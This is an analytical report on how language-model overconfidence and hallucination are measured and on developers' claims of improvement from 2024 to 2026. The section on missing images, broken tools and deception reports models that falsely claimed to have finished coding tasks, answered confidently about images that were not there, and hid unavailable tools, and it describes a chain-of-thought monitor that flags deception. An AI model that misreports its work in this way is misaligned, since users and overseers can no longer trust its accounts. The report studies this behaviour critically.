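# Overconfidence in frontier AI models across successive releases, 2024 to 2026

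## What overconfidence means and how it is scored

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, is overconfident when it gives a wrong answer although it could have declined, or when it states more confidence than its accuracy supports. Its false answers usually sound as fluent and definite as its true ones. Overconfidence matters most for people who cannot check an answer themselves, because they must rely almost entirely on the model's own signs of doubt.

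Developers have mostly discussed overconfidence as hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for cases where a model confidently generates an untrue answer. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5, its flagship of August 2025, "has significantly fewer hallucinations especially when reasoning". Checking such a claim, or whether frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) have improved from release to release, requires first deciding what to count. Common counts can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

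### Two kinds of overconfidence

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a small example of a model answering wrongly when it could have declined. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Inflated confidence can be detected only by asking the model for a number. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's models the 4,326 short factual questions in their SimpleQA set. They requested a best guess and the percentage chance that it was correct, which is the model's stated confidence. If a model is well calibrated, about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. The models fell well short of that standard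 and consistently overstated their confidence, although answers with higher percentages were right more often.

Miscalibration and wrong answers can occur separately. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., *Nature*, 2026) describes two extreme cases. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, while one that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration. We can therefore infer little about wrong answers from progress on stated confidence, so the two need separate measures.

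### Right, wrong and declined

On a factual test, a grader, usually another language model, marks each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention, meaning the model declined to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test run by the company Artificial Analysis, adds a small category for partially correct answers. In this section, *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number incorrect, *p* the number partially correct, *a* the number of abstentions, and *N* the total number of questions.

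| Measure | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | Share of all questions answered correctly |
| Abstention | a / N | Share of all questions declined |
| Wrong-answer share | i / N | Share of all questions answered wrongly |
| Hallucination rate | i / (i + p + a) | Wrong answers among all responses that were not correct |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N | One point per correct answer, minus one per wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100 |

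The definitions of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). That paper called the net score the Omniscience Index, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses the current name. Accuracy and hallucination rate are enough to calculate the other two measures. The wrong-answer share equals (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate, and the net score equals 100 × (accuracy − wrong-answer share).

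The following example compares three invented models on 100 questions. Guesser has learned more facts than Decliner and answers every question. Decliner often responds "I don't know." Decliner 2 is a later release from Decliner's developer.

| | Guesser | Decliner | Decliner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 35 | 70 |
| Wrong | 50 | 15 | 12 |
| Declined | 0 | 50 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 35% | 70% |
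| Wrong-answer share | 50% | 15% | 12% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 23% | 40% |
| Net score | 0 | 20 | 58 |

Guesser is clearly more accurate than Decliner but has a lower net score, because its 50 errors cancel its 50 correct answers. Decliner's advantage looks even larger when measured by hallucination rate. Guesser gives a wrong answer every time it lacks the right one, compared with 15 out of 65 such cases for Decliner.

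Decliner 2 is better than Decliner for nearly any user. It answers twice as many questions correctly and gives three fewer wrong answers, yet its hallucination rate is 40%, up from 23%, because the denominator, the number of questions not answered correctly, has shrunk from 65 to 30. The rate can rise even when a model makes no additional errors. If Decliner correctly answered ten of the questions it had declined and changed nothing else, its rate would rise from 15 in 65 to 15 in 55. Because the rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the wrong-answer share is the right measure of how often a user gets a false answer.

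Real releases show the same pattern. Jackson and colleagues report 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for GPT-5. For its successor, GPT-5.5, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience Index* lists 57% accuracy, and the website Live in the Future quotes an 86% hallucination rate. The hallucination rate rose by five points, while the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from about 49% to about 37%.

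Readers often use the wrong denominator for these hallucination rates, which are shares of the questions a model did not get right, not of all questions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro 54% accuracy and an 88% rate. Under that definition, the two would add up to 142% of the questions. The 88% applies to the 46% that the model did not get right, so about 40% of all its answers were wrong, which fits the net score of 13 in the same article. Live in the Future divides GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate by its 57% accuracy and gets 1.51 false answers for every correct one, but the true ratio is about 0.65. OpenAI adds to the confusion by using "rate of hallucination" for wrong answers as a share of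 all questions.

Graders also differ in how they separate wrong answers from declined ones. SimpleQA counts a response that contradicts the reference answer as incorrect, even if it is hedged. For example, a response is incorrect if it names the right footballer but adds that another may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure". AA-Omniscience counts a response as declined if it states that the model does not know, even if it then offers two candidate names. Percentages from the two tests are therefore not comparable, and comparisons between releases are safest within a single test.

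### When guessing pays

Whether a model should guess depends on the price of being wrong. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost *k* points and an abstention score 0, and let *q* be the chance that the guess is right. The expected score of guessing is

q − k(1 − q).

This exceeds zero when q(1 + k) > k, that is, when

q > k / (1 + k).

With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of success beats declining. With a penalty of 1, as in the net score, guessing pays above one half. A penalty of 3 moves the threshold to three quarters and a penalty of 9 to nine tenths. Kalai and colleagues state the same rule from the other end: to make a model answer only above a confidence of *t*, charge t/(1 − t) for an error. (Their 2025 text prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75. The formula gives 3, and the *Nature* paper has it right.)

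The choice of *k* can determine which model scores higher. Guesser scores 50 − 50k and Decliner 35 − 15k, so Guesser leads as long as the penalty for an error is below about 0.43 points. At a penalty of 9, Guesser falls to −400 and Decliner to −100, and both would have scored higher by declining every question. No single value suits every use, because a wrong load limit for a lift can do far more harm than a wrong date in a pub quiz. The net score's threshold of one half is a convention between these extremes.

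The net score also handles unanswered questions poorly. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model declining every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested, though even the model that answered least often attempted 42% of the questions. A net score near zero can come from a model that answers almost nothing or from one that is right and wrong about equally often, and readers need the accuracy to tell the two apart.

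Wei and colleagues tried another single-number score for SimpleQA, the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are correct. It leaves more room for guessing, because one more guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being correct exceeds half the model's current F-score. Decliner, with an F-score of 47%, would gain from guesses with a one-in-four chance of being correct, and Guesser still scores higher, at 50%. Wei and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, credited Kalai with spotting it, and recommended an explicit penalty for wrong answers to fix it.

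### Why ordinary benchmarks reward guessing

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, set the penalty for a wrong answer at zero. Kalai and colleagues used this fact in the best-known explanation of why overconfidence persists. It starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a newly pretrained model to make false statements about at least a fifth of those birthdays.

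Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, could teach it to admit ignorance instead, but this would lower its score on most benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine mark answers simply right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that declines when unsure. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, and under its rubric an admission of ignorance may rank below a fair reply containing factual errors. They propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored and stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, because they expect a few extra hallucination tests to have little influence alongside the existing benchmarks.

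OpenAI compared two of its own small models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The *Nature* paper reports a further test of the same two models. In a new run under ordinary conditions, GPT-5-mini was again less accurate than o4-mini, at 16.0% to 20.6%. The researchers then told both models that abstaining would earn nothing. GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini, while its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Its lower accuracy under ordinary conditions had come from a reluctance to guess, not from a lack of knowledge.

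A second experiment in the paper tested whether a simple safeguard would look worthwhile to a developer. Each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and declined if they were inconsistent. Accuracy fell for all four. With one point off for each error, all four improved:

| Model | Accuracy, without → with safeguard | Score at penalty 1, without → with safeguard |
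|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 |

These results show that the incentive exists, but it is harder to say how strongly it influences developers. OpenAI itself wrote that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and models developed under the same benchmarks have behaved very differently. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, GPT-4o declined 1% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35%, so a developer could evidently train for caution and accept lower accuracy. Three of the four researchers behind the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI, and its comparison of small models makes the company's newer product look good, though this does not affect the arithmetic.

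Scoring has also begun to change. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a widely quoted composite of nine tests, now takes 15% of its total from AA-Omniscience, with 10% based on accuracy and 5% on the non-hallucination rate, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. If both enter as plain percentages, a model with 50% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate raises its index score by guessing on that test only when its chance of being right is above roughly two thirds.

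### Scoring stated confidence

A single answer is either right or wrong, so nobody can tell from one answer whether "80% sure" was justified. Testers therefore sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The usual summary is the root-mean-square calibration error, which *TCSAlgBench* (2026) writes out in the form used for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions:

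calibration error = √ Σ (group's share of all answers) × (group's accuracy − group's mean stated confidence)²

Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% on 60 questions, of which it gets 36 right, and 50% on another 40, of which it gets 16 right. Its accuracy is 60% on the first group, 30 points below its stated confidence, and 40% on the second, 10 points below. The calibration error is √(0.6 × 30² + 0.4 × 10²), or about 24 points.

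Squaring the gap between stated confidence and accuracy removes its sign, so the error doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A model that says 60% and is right 90% of the time has the same error as one that says 90% and is right 60% of the time, but only the second is overconfident. Telling them apart requires comparing average stated confidence with accuracy, which are 74% and 52% in the example.

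Calibration error also depends on how difficult the test is. A model that gives 90% confidence for every answer has a calibration error of 80 points on an exam where it gets 10% right. If a successor gets 50% right with the same confidence, the error halves to 40 points, although the successor is no better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the leaderboard page for that test, reports calibration error next to accuracy, and the two should be read together. A falling error helps users either way, but it shows that models have become better at judging their own answers only if it falls by more than the rise in accuracy alone would produce.

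### The main releases, 2024 to 2026

The models in this report come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek. "Mini" or "Flash" in a model's name usually means a smaller, cheaper version, and Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus run from small to large. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early reasoning models, which generate long working before they answer. Many later models have adjustable reasoning effort, and the same model can score differently at each setting, so test results often carry a label such as "high", "xhigh" or "max".

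Release dates are less exact than they seem because developers often start with a preview or a few customers. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 for a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The months below show when each model first became available, including as a preview. Models without a month are listed by version under their year.

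| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (May), o1-preview (September), o1 (December) | GPT-4.5 (February), o3 and o4-mini (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra (September), GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February), Gemini 2.0 Flash (December) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), Gemini 3 Pro (November) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon |
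| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Claude Opus 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August), Sonnet 4.5 (September), Haiku 4.5 (October), Opus 4.5 (November) | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 (November) |
| xAI | Grok 2 (August) | Grok 3 (February), Grok 4 (July), Grok 4.1 (November) | Grok 4.20, Grok 4.7 |
| DeepSeek | V2 (May), V3 (December) | R1 (January), V3.1 (August), V3.2 (December) | V4 |

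## What OpenAI reported about its own models

OpenAI publishes a system card with its major releases, which reports its tests of the model, and usually a launch post that highlights a few results. The claim that GPT-5 and its successors are less overconfident comes from these documents. They need careful reading because OpenAI has used "hallucination rate" for three different quantities: the share of questions answered wrongly, the share of individual claims that are false, and the share of responses that contain any error.

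### Short factual questions, from GPT-4o to GPT-5

In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* showed overconfidence getting worse on PersonQA, the company's set of questions about people. The o3 model answered 59% of the questions correctly, up from 47% for the older o1, but it also answered 33% incorrectly, up from 16%. The smaller o4-mini got 36% right and 48% wrong, which OpenAI had expected because small models know less about the world.

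OpenAI explained o3's results by saying the model "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false, but the company said it needed more research to find the cause. The figures fit that explanation. If the rates of right and wrong answers are both shares of all questions, as they are in OpenAI's later SimpleQA results, o1 declined 37% of the PersonQA questions and o3 only 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. With one point added for each right answer and one subtracted for each wrong one, o1 would score 31 and o3 would score 26. The shift was smaller on SimpleQA, where wrong answers rose from 44% for o1 to 51% for o3, which declined no questions.

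OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) kept SimpleQA but dropped PersonQA from its hallucination tests. GPT-5 is a group of models: GPT-5-main, a fast model that succeeded GPT-4o; GPT-5-thinking, a reasoning model that succeeded o3; and smaller mini and nano versions. OpenAI ran SimpleQA without web access and published the figures in the first two columns below. The other two columns can be calculated from them.

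| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Declined, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 13% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 67% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 65% |

The larger models show very little of the caution that Kalai and colleagues illustrated by comparing GPT-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini. When GPT-5-thinking lacked the right answer, it declined to answer about one time in nine and gave a wrong answer the rest of the time. OpenAI described the results accurately in the system card, claiming a "slight improvement" over o3 for GPT-5-thinking and a significant improvement in abstention only for the mini version. Readers who saw only the mini comparison could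 easily have assumed it described GPT-5 as a whole.

The o3 figures also differ from those OpenAI published in April, when o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong on the same test. OpenAI takes its comparison figures from the latest version of each older model, so they can change from one system card to the next. GPT-5-thinking's wrong-answer rate is therefore six points lower than o3's by the August figures and eleven points lower by the April ones.

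### Factual errors in GPT-5's longer answers

The most widely quoted GPT-5 claims concern longer answers. In the launch post, as quoted by TechInformed, OpenAI said that GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's and, with thinking turned on, about 80% less likely than o3's. The tests used web search and anonymised prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic.

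OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the numbers behind these percentages. At least one major error appeared in 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses and 11.6% of GPT-5-main's, a reduction of 44%, and in 22.0% of o3's and 4.8% of GPT-5-thinking's, a reduction of 78%. The launch post rounded both reductions up and left out the word "major". The share of individual claims with any error, major or minor, fell by less, from 12.9% to 9.6% for the fast models (a 26% reduction) and from 12.7% to 4.5% for the reasoning models (65%). GPT-5-main also made fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o, 5.9 against 6.8, so fewer of its responses contained a major error probably in part because it said less.

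A language model with web access graded the claims. To validate it, OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. Even so, a grader that disagrees with people on a quarter of claims can only roughly measure error rates of 5% to 13%. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates themselves, provided the grader misjudges both models about equally often. The drop from 22.0% to 4.8% is too large to dismiss as grading noise.

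It is less clear how much of that drop reflects less overconfidence. A model with web search can look answers up, so better searching would lower the error rate without making the model any better at recognising what it does not know. The test also does not count how often a model admitted that it did not know the answer.

OpenAI therefore also tested the models with browsing off, using prompts from two public benchmarks. LongFact asks for detailed answers about concepts or about specific objects such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. The grading had two steps. First, o3 listed every relevant factual claim in a response. The claims then went in batches of ten to another instance of o3, which searched the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. The launch post summed up the result as roughly six times fewer hallucinations than o3. With browsing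 on, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, between 0.7% and 1.0% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were false across the three sets of prompts, against 4.5% to 5.7% of o3's. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* includes the fast models as well:

| False claims, browsing off | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
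| GPT-5-main | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |

The six-fold claim holds, but o3 was unusually easy to beat. GPT-4o, released 15 months before GPT-5, had lower error rates than GPT-5-thinking on both LongFact sets, as *Nature* reported in an article excerpted by Human Progress. GPT-5-main, which succeeded GPT-4o, did slightly worse than it on two of the three tests. GPT-5-thinking clearly improved on GPT-4o only on biographies. Most of the gain on these tests reversed the decline that OpenAI's first reasoning models had brought.

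The same choice of baseline affects OpenAI's claim that GPT-5-thinking produced eight times fewer hallucinations than o3 on difficult health conversations that at least two physicians had validated.

### Missing images, broken tools and deception

OpenAI also claimed that GPT-5 was more honest. In its launch post, quoted by Gizmodo, the company acknowledged that earlier models could learn to "be overly confident about an uncertain answer" or to lie about having finished a task. It groups both under deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or its actions. This definition covers overconfident answers only when the model expressed doubt in its reasoning and then answered firmly. Tests for deception will therefore miss a model that is confidently wrong and shows no doubt in its reasoning.

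OpenAI ran a monitor over a large sample of conversations representative of ChatGPT use to estimate how often deception occurs in practice. The monitor read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5-thinking. On an internal set of labelled conversations, 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. The 81% figure depends on how common deception is in the sample, so it may well be lower in ordinary traffic, where deception is rare.

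Three further tests gave the models tasks they could not do, where the honest reply was to say so. OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and recorded how often a model answered anyway. It also gave models questions that required browsing while the browsing tool returned errors, and coding tasks with an obstacle the models could not overcome. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports results from versions of these tests for GPT-5.2. The first two columns of figures below come from the August card and the last two from the December one.

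| Deception rate | o3 | GPT-5-thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | 34% | 89% (strict format), 54% (lenient) |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Obstructed coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |

The improvement from o3 to GPT-5-thinking is very large, but OpenAI had trained for it directly. It gave GPT-5-thinking tasks with missing images, disabled tools and impossible coding requirements, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. A fourth test, AbstentionBench by Kirichenko and colleagues, was less similar to that training. It consists of questions that are underspecified, rest on a false premise or have no answer. GPT-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. The gain was nine points,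 compared with 78 on the missing-image test.

GPT-5's improvement on questions about missing images did not carry over to GPT-5.2. In its launch post for GPT-5, OpenAI had presented the improvement as the main example of the model's honesty, reporting that o3 gave confident answers about images that weren't there 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 only 9%. Two releases later, GPT-5.2 answered 88.8% of the time. OpenAI attributed part of this to prompts with strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", which left no room to point out that the image was missing, and said that the model had put following instructions ahead of abstaining. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 still answered 54% of the time when the format was lenient, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1. The August and December versions of the test may differ in detail, so the rise from 9% to 34% is uncertain. That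 doubt doesn't apply to the rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, because OpenAI ran both models on the same version.

GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 on the coding tasks. OpenAI considered some of these failures arguably benign because the model, when given a task that did not match the code, tried to write the whole codebase from scratch instead of falsely reporting success.

Deception rates in production traffic moved the other way, with a surprisingly high figure for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published when the model was released in November 2025, contained no test of either hallucination or deception. Users had the model for a month before the GPT-5.2 card put its deception rate at 7.7%, well above the 2.1% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5. The same card described GPT-5.2's 1.6% as "slightly lower than GPT-5", so the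 high figure for GPT-5.1 looks like a real setback and not the product of a stricter monitor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported results from new tests. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work on coding tasks four times as often as Astra and was ten times as likely not to mention that its search tool was unavailable. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage dishonesty in its products. The card's deception tests did not include the missing-image test, on which GPT-5.2 had done badly.

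### Claims about facts after GPT-5

OpenAI's launch claim for GPT-5.2 and its system card give different impressions. According to AiNews, the launch claim was that, on a set of ChatGPT queries, GPT-5.2 Thinking produced responses with errors 30% less often than GPT-5.1 Thinking. In the card, OpenAI wrote that the model performed "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. These can both be true because GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5. The card shows the results only as charts, from which Aigazine took major-error rates of 7.3% of responses for GPT-5, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. By those values, GPT-5.2's rate was about a third lower than GPT-5.1's and about a fifth lower than GPT-5's.

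These charts also show that the figures in one card are hardly comparable with those in the next. In August, OpenAI had reported errors in 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims and major errors in 4.8% of its responses. In December, the same model's figures were 1.1% and 7.3%. The first fell by three quarters while the second rose by half, so something other than the model's general reliability must have changed, possibly the prompts, the grader, the definition of an error or the version of GPT-5 in use. Within the December chart, the share of false claims fell from 1.1% for GPT-5-thinking to 0.8% for GPT-5.2. Comparing GPT-5.2's figure with the 4.5% reported in August would make the improvement look more than five-fold.

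In March 2026 OpenAI switched its factual-error test from a representative sample of conversations to prompts on which users had flagged factual errors. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses 18% less likely to contain any error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no section on hallucinations, so the comparison came without a published error rate, a description of the grader or a statement of whether browsing was on.

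Flagged prompts concentrate on cases that matter to users, but they favour newer models. For each prompt in the set, some earlier model failed. A newer model that fails on different prompts would do better on this set even if it made just as many mistakes overall, because nobody has yet collected the prompts it fails on. The size of this advantage depends on how many of the flags came from users of the baseline model.

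The 18% reduction in responses containing errors is the relevant figure for users who read whole answers. It can be smaller than the 33% reduction in false claims because a response with several false claims still contains an error after some are removed. Longer answers would widen the gap further, and GPT-5.4's answers on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, averaged 3,311 characters, against 2,676 for GPT-5.2.

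Two months later, OpenAI compared two of its "Instant" models, which answer quickly, with little or no reasoning, and serve as the default in ChatGPT. Peters reported in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that the new default, GPT-5.5 Instant, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged. GPT-5.3 Instant was the baseline because, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) notes, there is no GPT-5.4 Instant. These percentages cannot extend the GPT-5.4 result, because that result compared two reasoning models.

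OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. According to a summary by Tabbit, the card covers hallucinations, plots results against reasoning effort, and uses the latest snapshots of older models, so its figures may not match those in earlier cards. In an August update, OpenAI said it measures safety at the lowest reasoning settings its products use, because most usage happens there. This makes the safety results harder to compare with the GPT-5 results for which OpenAI had compared reasoning models.

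For GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI again used conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged, this time measuring both whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the error the user had reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones, especially at low reasoning settings. The selection problem is greatest in the second measure, because a new model fails only if it repeats an old model's specific mistake. OpenAI also warned that error rates on such prompts are much higher than in normal use.

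OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark" and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%, where lower is better. These are probably not rates of factual errors. The scores appear in the table of alignment results, and Sol's is 2.9 times Astra's. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to describe its own capabilities inaccurately, and calls the test behind that claim a hallucination evaluation. If the two are the same test, the 4.2% concerns false statements about what Astra can do, such as claiming access to a tool it lacks, and not how often it gets a date or a drug dose wrong.

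### Which measures lasted

No single measure of overconfidence appears in all of OpenAI's cards from o3 to GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the main measures across six of those cards. GPT-5.4's result on user-flagged prompts is in brackets because OpenAI announced it outside the card.

| Measure | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
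| SimpleQA | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| LongFact and FActScore | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Errors on representative ChatGPT prompts | – | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| Errors on user-flagged prompts | – | – | – | – | (yes) | yes |
| Deception in ChatGPT traffic | – | yes | – | yes | simulated | – |
| Missing image | – | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| Broken browsing or search tool | – | yes | – | yes | – | new version |
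| Deception in coding | – | yes | – | yes | – | new version |

"Simulated" means that OpenAI took old conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. This lets OpenAI check a model before release, mainly to catch serious regressions, and differs from monitoring live traffic.

OpenAI's reports offer only a chain of separate comparisons for judging whether its models became less overconfident between August 2025 and September 2026. Each compares a new model with a recent one, and the prompts change. Multiplying the percentages together would be a mistake, because each was a relative improvement on its own set of prompts, and GPT-5.1 shows that a release can get worse without the launch documents recording it. There are still good reasons to retire a test, such as when models reach the top score or developers learn that it rewards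 the wrong thing.

Only OpenAI holds ChatGPT users' conversations, so only OpenAI can test a new model on a fair sample of what those users ask. Testing two models on the same prompts with the same grader gives good evidence of change between those two. On this basis, GPT-5-thinking made far fewer factual errors than o3 with web search on, and Astra probably makes fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Nobody outside the company can repeat such a test, however, because the conversations are private. The results also don't allow a comparison with rivals. The Astra launch post lists scores for Anthropic's and Google's models on many coding, science and computer-use benchmarks, but gives no hallucination scores for them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards at length, complained in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's cards lack a lot of what Anthropic's contain.

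The published figures can also change after release. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* on changes that OpenAI made after Astra's launch, under the headline *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. According to the card's change log, by 22 September OpenAI had corrected Astra's HealthBench scores, which a misconfiguration had affected. It had also updated some of the alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

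Outsiders can most easily check OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, LongFact and FActScore, which OpenAI has stopped using. All three tests are public, and OpenAI published its grading prompts for the long-answer tests, so anyone with access to two models can rerun the comparison. GPT-5 was the last model in the table for which OpenAI reported any of the three.

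## What Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek reported about their own models

OpenAI stopped reporting SimpleQA results after GPT-5, but in December 2025 Google cited results on a cleaned-up version of the test as evidence that its Gemini models had become more factual. Anthropic uses a different test and counts correct, wrong and declined answers separately. xAI counts false claims in answers its models write using web search, and DeepSeek's best-known claim concerns tasks such as summarising. A reported fall in errors or hallucinations therefore means something different at each company.

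### Google's accuracy gains

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a test that models answer without tools, rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google researchers derived the test from OpenAI's SimpleQA, which had some wrong reference answers and too many questions on certain topics. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) explains that they kept 1,000 questions, modified some of them and improved the grading model's instructions. Politics is the largest topic, with 18% of the questions, followed by science and technology with 16%, according to the *SimpleQA Verified* page published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

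Google's announcement reported an accuracy of 72.1% but did not divide the other 27.9% of questions into wrong answers and abstentions. Gemini 3 Pro probably answered nearly all of those incorrectly, because its scores on the original SimpleQA in the *Nature* paper imply that it answered about 28% of questions incorrectly and declined 1%.

Google published the SimpleQA Verified result alongside FACTS, a set of four tests that it built and its subsidiary Kaggle runs. FACTS Parametric consists of short closed-book questions, while in FACTS Search the models can use a search tool. FACTS Grounding requires long answers based only on a supplied document, and FACTS Multimodal consists of questions about images. Google said Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the search test and 35% lower on the closed-book test.

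"Error" here covers every response that was not correct, including "I don't know". The figures in the technical paper, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), make this clear. Gemini's accuracy with search rose from 63.9% to 83.8%, so the share of responses that were not correct fell from 36.1% to 16.2%, which is the 55% reduction. The paper also reports the share of questions declined, which it calls the hedging rate. Subtracting the hedging rate from the share that were not correct gives the approximate share of wrong answers, since the grader left very few responses undecided.

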